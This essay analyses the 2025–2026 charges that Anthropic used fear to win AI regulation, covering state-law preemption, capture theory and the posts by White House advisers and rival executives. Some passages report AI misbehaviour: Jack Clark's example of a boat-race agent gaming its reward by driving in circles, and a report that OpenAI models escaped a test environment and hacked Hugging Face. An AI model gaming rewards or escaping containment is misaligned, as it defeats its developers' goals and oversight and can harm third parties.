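# The 2025 attacks on Anthropic as pro-regulation and what they imply for AI industry self-governance

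## Background: the company, the disputed rules and two opposite suspicions

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, is a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. It has long presented itself as cautious. In 2025 White House AI advisers, technology investors and the political groups they funded accused it of using fear to win regulation that would protect it from competitors. Some AI safety advocates had already made nearly the opposite complaint, that a lab with a reputation for responsibility makes it look safe to let the whole industry regulate itself. Both complaints are about the laws that bind AI companies in the United States, which in 2025 were mostly state statutes that the White House was trying to curb.

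### The company and its voluntary rules

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2020 and founded Anthropic. Fortune dates the new company to 2020, and Built In's *Anthropic* dates it to 2021. Fortune attributes the split partly to the founders' worry that OpenAI was putting too much emphasis on commercial products, while Built In attributes it to doubts about OpenAI's commitment to safety. The founders set Anthropic up as a Delaware public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which the lawyers who designed the company's governance published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains what this form allows. Directors may weigh stockholders' returns alongside the public mission in the company's charter and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Anthropic's chartered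 mission is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Anthropic thinks AI may be dangerous but builds it anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that staying out would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building too fast would be reckless. So Anthropic tries to show that a lab can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". Amodei calls this a race to the top. The plan requires Anthropic to do well, and *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a page about the company's governance, ties the race to Anthropic's own technical and commercial viability. The page adds that public benefit and commercial success often reinforce each other. That may be true, but it makes it hard for an outsider to tell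 the safety argument from the business interest.

Much of Anthropic's safety work is industry self-governance, in which companies set, apply and check their own safety rules without being legally required to. The best-known example is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, released in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe; version 3.0, released in February 2026, no longer contained that commitment, according to Tech Trenches' critical essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Anthropic could make both decisions alone because the policy was its own. The company writes on its governance page that it invests in its own governance because the laws and social norms that constrain other industries "have yet to catch up with AI". Amodei says the company has also argued for regulation throughout,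 and that critics have accused it of hype and regulatory capture for doing so.

### State laws, the moratorium and the executive order

Congress had passed no general AI law by 2025, so states were passing their own. That July, the libertarian magazine Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more pending in *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Their subjects included algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and transparency, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025).

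The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution lets federal law override conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption, as R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains. In the AI debate, the word means a federal measure that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for President Trump's tax and spending bill, H.R. 1. *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that the bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI. PolitiFact quotes its broad ban on enforcing state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems. The House offered no federal AI rules to replace them. Unless Congress acted later, AI companies would have been bound only by general law and their own policies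 for that decade.

The Senate turned the ban into a condition on funding, but how much funding was disputed. A Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025) described a restriction that would only have kept states that regulate AI from tapping a new $500 million fund. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the language held $42 billion of broadband grants hostage, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* repeats the charge. A later draft by the Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2025), suggests how both readings could arise. The condition applied to states that took some of the new $500 million. But if such a state then enforced its AI laws, officials could take back "grant funds awarded" to it, and the draft did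 not limit that power to the new money.

That draft, a compromise, cut the ban to five years and exempted generally applicable laws on matters such as child online safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness, so long as they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The deal collapsed on the night of the vote. Cruz told the Senate that it would have passed easily and that the other side had backed out. Blackburn answered that Congress had shown it could not legislate on emerging technology and that the states were the ones protecting children and performers. Cruz withdrew the compromise, and the Senate adopted amendment 2814, from Blackburn and Cantwell, which removed the whole section.

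The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, with only the Republican Thom Tillis against. The Congressional Record lists the vote under 30 June, when the overnight session began, while the legislative history in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) dates it to 1 July. The bill became law without the moratorium on 4 July. The margin does not prove that almost nobody in the Senate wanted preemption, although people often cite it as proof. Cruz defended a five-year ban on the floor and then voted to strike, and he had suggested a voice vote because many colleagues would prefer not to go on record.

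Still, the Senate Commerce Committee statement lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general against the measure, along with groups ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) named Microsoft, Meta and two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, on the losing side.

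House Republican leaders again considered preempting state AI laws in November, possibly through the annual defence authorisation bill, according to the Center for American Progress report *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. NOTUS (2026), a Washington news outlet, counted two failed efforts in Congress to limit state AI laws in 2025, both of which faced bipartisan opposition.

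Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He gave the Attorney General 30 days to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a review identifying "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose access to part of their remaining broadband money, which revived in another form the funding condition the Senate had rejected in July. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state ones, and asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The bill was to exempt state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure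 and the states' own purchase and use of AI.

The executive order could not repeal state laws, but it directed federal lawyers and grant officers to work against them while the White House waited for legislation. Some of its reasoning bears directly on Anthropic. Trump complained that fifty different regimes make compliance harder "particularly for start-ups", which is close to the worry behind the charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic. He also told the Commerce Department to look for laws that may compel AI developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. Those could include transparency laws, which make developers publish safety procedures and report serious incidents but do not license or block models. Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture two months earlier, was then Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and Trump gave that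 office a role in nearly every step of the order.

### Regulatory capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, or one firm in it, shapes rules or regulators to serve itself, for instance by burdening rivals. The idea owes much of its standing to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, *The theory of economic regulation*, although he never used the phrase there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry can use the state's power to coerce, which no private firm lawfully has. Cash subsidies attract newcomers who will share them, so firms do better with rules that keep newcomers out. He hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will seek to control entry.

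Stigler's main example is truck regulation in the early 1930s, when American railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks and every state limited trucks' size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one. The stated reason for weight limits, damage to roads, was a real one. Stigler compared 48 states and found that both this public interest and private interests had shaped the rules. Limits on four-wheeled trucks were looser where the roads were better. Limits were also looser where farmers owned more trucks, and where rail hauls were longer and the railroads had less to fear from trucks.

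Later economists accept Stigler's insight but make a weaker claim than he did. A fifty-year reassessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, points out that rules which do good on balance can still favour large firms. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) recounts his examples. Wealthy drug companies can more easily afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of the market. So a cost advantage for big companies does not by itself establish capture. Big companies also don't always benefit most from regulation. Stigler's own figures for oil import quotas in 1959 show that the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent, because small firms have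 more influence in politics than in the market.

Capture theory did less to explain why people support a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), published while he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, addressed that gap. Baptists lobby for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they object to drink. Bootleggers support the same laws because they sell drink illegally and want their legal competitors closed. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) argued that lasting social regulation needs both groups, since neither moral appeal nor money is enough to pass a bill alone. He added that the self-interested group cares most about the details, because bootleggers want a law that stops legal Sunday sales without stopping Sunday drinking.

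For AI, safety advocates would be the Baptists, and any company that profits from the rules they want would be the bootlegger. Anthropic's accusers say it is a bootlegger posing as a Baptist. Yandle described similar behavior among businesses that supported the Kyoto climate protocol, writing that the bootleggers had begun to appear "in Baptist costumes". His theory cannot show that Anthropic is one of them, since a sincere company and a cynical one might back the same bill. It does suggest examining who has to comply, at what cost, and whether the bill's details serve its stated purpose or only the firm that asked for them.

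### The legitimization thesis

The safety advocates' suspicion concerns law that nobody gets round to passing. According to the legitimization thesis, a visibly responsible AI lab makes self-governance look adequate and so weakens the case for binding rules, meaning legal duties that a government can enforce with penalties. The argument runs as follows:

1. A lab behaves well voluntarily. It publishes a safety policy, say, and tests its models for dangerous abilities when no law requires it to.
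2. Legislators, journalists and the public see this and infer that voluntary conduct is enough.
3. Demand for binding rules falls, and bills fail or come out weaker.
4. Less careful companies benefit, because they too escape the law, though they did nothing to earn the trust.

The thesis depends mainly on the inference that if a lab behaves well voluntarily, voluntary conduct is enough, and this inference is the easiest part to doubt. One lab's good behaviour supports a conclusion about the industry only if the other labs will behave similarly, a belief that Anthropic's talk of a race to the top encourages. A legislator could equally draw the opposite conclusion, that a law requiring every company to publish a safety policy would hardly be ruinous, since one company can publish a policy and still make money. The thesis also assumes that demand for AI law depends heavily on how people see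 the leading labs. That seems doubtful for a law against deepfakes but more plausible for rules on catastrophic risk, where outsiders have little to go on besides the companies' own tests and reports.

People tend to shift between two versions of the thesis. The first is that the lab cultivates a responsible image in order to keep binding law away. Evidence for this claim about intent would have to come from the lab's own conduct, such as private lobbying against bills whose aims it praises in public. The second is that the lab, whatever its motives, has the effect of reassuring people and so making regulation seem less urgent. This could be true even of a lab that sincerely called for regulation in every speech, and the relevant evidence is what legislators, voters and rival companies did. A lab's public support for a law counts against the claim about intent, but it makes the claim about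 effect only somewhat harder to sustain, since a lab that keeps saying voluntary measures are insufficient is at least contradicting the inference in the second step.

Under the capture charge, Anthropic causes too much law, which imposes costs on smaller or later companies, while under the legitimization thesis it causes too little, which leaves the public without the protection of binding rules. When Anthropic endorses a state bill, people who believe the capture charge see confirmation, but people who suspect the company of wanting no law at all find the endorsement hard to explain. If Anthropic kept quiet and relied on its own policy, the reactions would be reversed.

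A critic can hold both views at once, but only about certain laws. A company might support a light statute because it already meets the requirements, its smaller rivals do not, and the statute reduces the pressure on legislators to pass a stricter one. Such a statute would overburden the rivals without protecting the public enough. Whether any actual statute fits this description depends on its terms, whom it exempts, and whether a stricter bill had a realistic chance of passing.

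## The White House advisers' accusation

In October 2025, White House advisers accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture after one of its founders published an essay about his fear of AI. The accusation was only two sentences on social media, so readers have to piece together the reasoning behind it from later posts, interviews and official documents.

### Clark's essay

Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, gave a talk at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and published the text in his newsletter, Import AI, on 13 October 2025. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares humanity to a child who mistakes shapes in a dark bedroom for creatures, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark says that people who turn the light on AI instead find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".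 He adds that some people are spending huge sums to persuade the public that AI is only a tool.

Clark argues that developers grow these systems more than they design them, and do not fully understand the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before, showed more signs of "situational awareness" than earlier models, meaning that it sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI tool. Clark says his worry doesn't depend on whether such a system is really self-aware. He also recalls an AI agent that he and Dario Amodei wrote about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. It was supposed to win a boat race, but it learned to drive in circles and set itself on fire because hitting the same barrel repeatedly earned more points than finishing. Clark sees the same problem in a language model that developers reward for seeming helpful. AI tools had also begun to write significant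 parts of the code for their successors. He calls himself a technology optimist, meaning that he expects AI to become extremely powerful, and says he is also "deeply afraid".

The policy Clark asks for is mild by comparison. He wants AI companies to listen to labour groups, religious leaders and others. He says people who are anxious about jobs should "force us to share economic data", and people who fear for children, or fear AI systems with goals their makers did not intend, should force the labs to publish what they know about those problems too. This amounts to a transparency law. He does not ask for licences or government approval of new models.

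One passage gives suspicious readers more grounds for the accusation. Clark observes that public debates can lead to far more drastic policies than private ones, because "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". He expects a crisis, wants policy ideas ready for it, and thinks the best course for now is to tell many more people what the labs are worried about. Depending on their view of Anthropic, readers will see this as candour or as a plan to turn alarm into law. Clark does say that the labs should listen first and write policy afterwards, which would be odd if he already had a bill prepared. But he plainly expects public alarm to make regulation easier.

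### The posts by Sacks and Krishnan

David Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). Sacks did not address Clark's evidence or his request for transparency. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

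Sacks wrote the post from his personal account, as Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* pointed out. He was then a special government employee, a temporary position that limited him to 130 days of service, and he had co-founded a venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. The White House did not immediately comment when Fortune asked about the dispute, Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. So the post was not a statement of government policy, although Sacks was the president's chief adviser on AI.

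On 15 October, Lee's Bloomberg column *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025) described the post as the latest sign of a frustration that had been building for months. Sacks denied that he was targeting the company, writing that "nothing could be further from the truth", and noted that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for government use. He blamed Anthropic's own government affairs and media strategy, which he said presented the company "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration". Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) also reported this remark. This complaint is about political loyalty, and whether it is valid does not depend on the claim about regulatory capture.

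A few days later Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor whose firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Sacks dismissed Hoffman as a funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes Sacks as saying that the real issue was the company's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI", along with other AI rules, through Democratic-run states such as California. The article interprets this as a reference to Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium on state AI laws and its support for SB 53, a new California transparency law for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither position has much to do with whether a chatbot leans left. Sacks had also praised SB 53 the week before as a good candidate for a national framework, according to *AI #138 Part 2*, an issue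 of thezvi's AI newsletter that was scathing about his post. If so, he objected less to the law's content than to California passing it.

Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, shared one of Sacks's posts that week and complained of an "AI safety industrial complex", Nolan reported. He argued that safety groups were using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws" that would bind every other state, and warned that too much regulation could let China dominate AI.

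In a longer post, which thezvi's newsletter quotes at length, Krishnan granted that the safety organisations employ smart people who do good technical work, but complained that they filter evidence. He asked how many of their employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10 percent, and why funders like Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives heavily to AI safety, pay for most forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. He also imagined someone in 1997 studying Google's search algorithm as a biological weapons risk and stopping it. thezvi considered the post a far better way to disagree than Sacks's, but objected to the search comparison because almost nobody raised such alarms about search engines, while many people, including some AI developers, raise them about AI.

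Sacks returned to the theme in November with a post about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict AI rules or a halt to development. She traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence to do the most good, and estimates that they have spent more than $1 billion in total on extreme AI risks. Sacks concluded that "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

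That poll shows a difference between two countries but not its cause. Weiss-Blatt's total also includes money for studying and reducing the risks, so only part of it can have paid for persuasion. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson responded that the organisation supports nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits.

### What the administration said officially

Members of the administration had begun making a more general case in official settings months before Clark's essay. Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy* quotes Vice President JD Vance's speech to an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Vance said that when "a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations," the government ought to ask whether the rules would serve the people or the incumbent. *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a Platformer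 column by a journalist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, connects the speech to a belief then common among Trump officials that people greatly exaggerate what AI can do. But Vance's question is sensible even for someone who takes the dangers seriously, and the answer can differ from one rule to the next.

The White House defended the moratorium by arguing that fifty sets of state rules would sow chaos and slow innovation, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Trump repeated the point about start-ups in his executive order of December 2025. The order's text in the Federal Register makes two further complaints that resemble the October posts. Trump wrote that state laws increasingly make companies "embed ideological bias within models", and cited Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. This is close to Sacks's remark about "Woke AI". Trump also objected that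 some states regulate beyond their borders, much as Krishnan had said of California. The resemblance is unsurprising, since Krishnan helped draft the order, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group. The advisers' complaints about cost and conflicting rules thus became government policy. But Trump blamed the states for their laws, and did not mention Anthropic or repeat the allegation that the company had engineered those laws by spreading fear.

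At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in October 2025, Sacks said China was the only country with the talent, resources and expertise to beat the United States in AI. By January 2026 he was warning that America could lose the AI race because of too much "pessimism" (Bove, 2026).

### The argument at its strongest

None of these statements contains the whole argument, but together they supply the parts. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, sums up the core of it as Sacks was still putting it in August 2026. Anthropic uses fear of AI to persuade the government to pass strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and so removes competition from start-ups and open-source models. With the patchwork of state laws and China added, the case looks like this:

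| Step | Kind of claim | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from a leading lab raise demand for AI laws | Fact | Polls over time, and the reasons legislators give for their bills |
| The laws carry fixed costs, such as lawyers, reports and audits | Fact | What companies actually spend on compliance |
| Large labs absorb these costs and start-ups cannot | Fact | Exemptions in the laws, and how many firms enter or leave the market |
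| Fifty state regimes multiply the cost | Fact | How much the state laws differ, and how many apply to the same company |
| China gains because its companies do not carry the same burden | Partly fact, partly forecast | Chinese law, and whether American rules delay new models |
| The warnings exaggerate the danger | Mostly judgement, for now | Evidence about AI risks, which experts read very differently |
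| The lost competition matters more than the added safety | Judgement | No measurement alone, since people value the two differently |

The point about fixed costs is the strongest. Suppose a law costs every company $1 million a year. Kahn puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2026 at $65 billion, so the law would take less than 0.002% of it. The same $1 million would be a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that earns $5 million. A lab in Anthropic's position could favour such a law for excellent reasons and still gain an advantage over its smaller rivals.

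How far this argument applies to a real law depends on whom the law covers. California's SB 53 exempts the start-up in this example because of its $500 million threshold, so the argument would have to concern companies that hope to grow past the threshold, or later laws without one. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible" for what the states had done. A general link between fear and regulation isn't enough to support that claim, and Gizmodo found little evidence for it.

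The complaint about fifty regimes is in tension with Krishnan's complaint about California. A critic can worry about either outcome, but both can't fully happen at once. If every state writes different rules, a company may have to pay for compliance many times over. If California's rules in effect govern the whole country, as Krishnan feared, most companies will build one system to satisfy California and use it everywhere. That may be undemocratic for people in the other states, but it is cheaper than building fifty systems.

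The argument about China has a similar difficulty. The large labs are the companies that compete with China at the frontier, and if they absorb the cost of regulation easily, it will not slow them much. The harm would have to come some other way, perhaps through the loss of start-ups that might have overtaken them. In August 2026 Sacks wrote that an AI regulator, which he called "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that license drivers, would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Such queues would delay even the richest lab, so the China argument is much stronger against a licensing system than against a transparency law, which makes no model wait for approval. Sacks added that China "will not adopt the same constraints". Kahn replies that some of China's existing rules, on data labelling and on marking AI-generated content, are already stricter than American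 ones. He is right about those rules, but they do not show that China would copy an approval process for frontier models.

A reader might accept every factual step in the accusation and still want the regulation. Kahn points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily, that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow than small owners do, and that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He thinks the public is better off with food safety law than without it. Restaurants are cheap to open compared with frontier AI labs, so their survival is weak evidence about AI, but he is right that showing a rule reduces competition doesn't settle whether it is worth having. Sam Peltzman makes a similar point about drug safety rules, which favour wealthy companies and may still be worth having.

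### Whether the charge needs bad faith

The economic argument holds even if Clark was sincere, because a start-up's compliance costs are the same whatever the motives of those who lobbied for the law. The same people can also be both of Bruce Yandle's "Baptists and bootleggers", supporting regulation on moral grounds and profiting from it. Someone who runs a large lab and fears AI will naturally prefer safety rules that a large lab can afford to follow, and may never notice the preference. Evidence of sincerity, which Anthropic's defenders often produce, therefore does less to answer the charge than they suppose.

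Sacks claims more than the economic argument requires. "Strategy" implies a plan, and "fear-mongering" implies stirring up alarm without good reason. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, took the core of the accusation to be that safety talk is a mere commercial tactic. He called this a convenient line for the accelerationists in the White House, who favour rapid AI development with few legal limits. After years of listening to companies, he judged that people like Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

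thezvi collected similar reactions. One came from a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, Roon, who wrote that "it's obvious they are sincere", and a competitor's employee has little reason to flatter Anthropic. Another commenter, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued that nobody would publish an essay that sounds so strange to ordinary people without believing it. That argument is weaker than it looks. 404 Media, which had no sympathy for Sacks, observed that many critics of the AI industry also think its frightening talk is self-serving, because it makes the companies seem more powerful and valuable. If so, sounding strange can pay.

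The advisers did not agree on what kind of bad faith they were alleging. Krishnan told the safety organisations that it was hard to trust their policy work because there was "an ideology you are being sold behind it", which implies sincere belief. The donors Sacks placed in the "Doomer Industrial Complex" also look more like zealots than businessmen protecting a market. In August 2026, while still accusing Amodei of regulatory capture, Sacks wrote that Amodei believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", whereas his own side thinks it "too powerful to centralize". That describes a real disagreement about who should control the technology, and it is a better account of Amodei's position than "fear-mongering" was. It does not rebut the economic argument.

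### The charge in September 2026

Conservative commentators took up the accusation in September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that the leading labs slow down together and give outside evaluators, such as the testing group METR, access to their offices and systems. Sacks had by then left his post as AI adviser and chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He replied that the labs were free to slow down without permission and should stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". If they insisted on a regulatory framework of their own, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

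*Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, endorsed Sacks. It called Amodei a phony and objected to his proposal for cooperation with China, saying it would give up the American lead. It also quoted Sacks telling the labs to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". Sacks gave a commercial reason for caution that was unrelated to keeping out competitors. He argued that customers wanted reliable models and developers feared lawsuits after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But if the market already rewards labs for slowing down, they have less need to capture a regulator to make caution profitable.

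Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, made a fuller case in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). He defined capture as a company taking control of the officials who enforce a law. As an example, he said the old Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new trunk airlines in 40 years. Sacks's 2025 accusation concerned how state laws came to pass, while Erickson was more concerned with who would staff a future federal agency. He predicted that its experts would come from nonprofits that Anthropic's investors fund, and that METR would do the evaluating.

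Erickson found his best evidence in Amodei's own essay. Amodei had asked for third-party audits, which Erickson called a fixed cost that large companies can absorb and start-ups cannot. Amodei had said nothing about product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and so would cost Anthropic more. Amodei had also written that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government mediated the labs' discussions. Erickson read this as the head of a dominant firm asking for official cover while competitors agreed on how fast to move. His worry fits George Stigler's view that industries turn to the state for powers that no private firm has. But competitors who wanted to coordinate lawfully on safety would need the same mediation, so the request is equally consistent with an honest motive.

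The two concrete harms that Erickson predicted are harder to follow. He wrote that if Congress tied an approval process to model size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not". But a size threshold would normally determine who has to seek approval, so Anthropic would have to apply and the start-ups below the threshold would be exempt. He then named Meta as the most exposed competitor, because it gives its models away and was only about four months behind. Meta is not a start-up, and it could use a slowdown that bound only the leaders to catch up. Erickson's prediction about Meta comes true only if the rules hold it back too, which depends on how they are written.

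Much of the column is about money and publicity. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, saying the industry was "gambling with our lives". Erickson reported that the first three accounts to spread the post belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs donations by Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. He added that Coxon had once held a scholarship from the foundation of another investor, Dustin Moskovitz, and that 76 percent of a sample of 3,500 accounts that reposted Coxon were foreign. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the usual foreign share for a post with 165 million views.

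The overlap between investors and donors is stronger evidence. "The people who own Anthropic also fund the movement demanding that Anthropic be regulated," Erickson wrote. Two investors are only part of Anthropic's ownership, and someone who fears AI might well fund both a cautious lab and a campaign for AI laws. Such a person still stands to profit if the laws favour the lab, and readers of the research and advocacy he pays for should know about the investment. Coxon is a poor witness for a plot to help Anthropic, since he resigned from the company in protest and included it in his accusation.

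## The campaign by AI investors and rival executives

AI investors complained of regulatory capture two years before Sacks did, though Anthropic was not yet their main target. By 2026, some of them were funding an election campaign that cost tens of millions of dollars and often ran advertisements that never mentioned AI.

### Andreessen's essay and the rivals' remarks

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called fear of AI a moral panic and used Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" model to explain who profits from it. He called the Baptists "naive ideologues" and the bootleggers "cynical operators", and wrote that the bootleggers often get what they want: "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). A month later, he made the same argument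 on a podcast that his firm sponsored (Fortune, 2023).

Andreessen went beyond Yandle in saying that the bootleggers win. He also sorted people by character, although one person can be both sincere and self-interested. Sacks's talk of "fear-mongering" and his later complaint that the labs wanted to form a cartel are closer to Andreessen's version than to Yandle's. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, which generally gain from light regulation, so its opposition to AI laws is no freer of self-interest than a large lab's support for them.

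Sam Altman of OpenAI was the best-known AI executive asking for regulation when Andreessen's essay appeared. The month before, he had told the Senate that the government should license powerful models. Two years later, Andreessen and OpenAI's president were funding the same super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates. Andreessen could reply that his argument applies to whoever wants the rules, and Altman had by then turned against government approval of new models. But Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had also invested in OpenAI.

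In 2025, rival executives made the charge against Anthropic itself. At the VivaTech conference in Paris that June, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters that he disagreed with almost everything Dario Amodei said. He said Amodei thought AI was so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. Nvidia had a separate dispute with Anthropic, which favoured tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. In May, an Nvidia spokesperson had accused Anthropic of telling tall tales about how smugglers moved those chips.

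Huang's version of the charge is the most extreme and the hardest to support. SB 53, the California transparency law that Anthropic backed later that year, does not stop other companies from building frontier models. Despite the disagreement, Nvidia agreed that November to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a narrower allegation in November 2025. Anthropic had just reported that Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign, and Senator Chris Murphy had responded by calling for urgent regulation. LeCun told Murphy on X that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. He wrote that they were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

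LeCun's worry about open models is partly justified. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot take them back or control how others alter them. A law that required developers to monitor or shut down their models would therefore be much harder on Meta, which had built its strategy on giving models away, than on Anthropic, which keeps its best models on its own servers. A law that only required a published safety policy would burden the two about equally. LeCun's separate claim about the studies would need evidence about the hacking campaign, which his post did not give.

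### Leading the Future

Andreessen Horowitz contributed mainly money to the campaign. In August 2025 the firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in initial funding. The other backers included the investor Ron Conway, the AI search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, according to Fortune (2025). The group planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

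A Democrat and a Republican run Leading the Future. Josh Vlasto once worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo, and Zac Moffatt was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign. "Leading the Future is here to make sure innovation wins," they said in their launch statement, reprinted in AlbanyCEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). PYMNTS reported that they promised to oppose policies that would stifle innovation or let China overtake the United States, and that they presented the group as a counterforce to a broad movement to delay AI. Three months later, Sacks called roughly the same movement the "Doomer Industrial Complex." Fortune expected the group to counter the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two eminent AI researchers who don't work for an AI lab.

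Its leaders said they opposed a whole movement that included Anthropic. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, nonetheless thinks Anthropic was the cause. Without the company's efforts to advance state laws, he told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." This is a hedged, informed guess about other people's motives.

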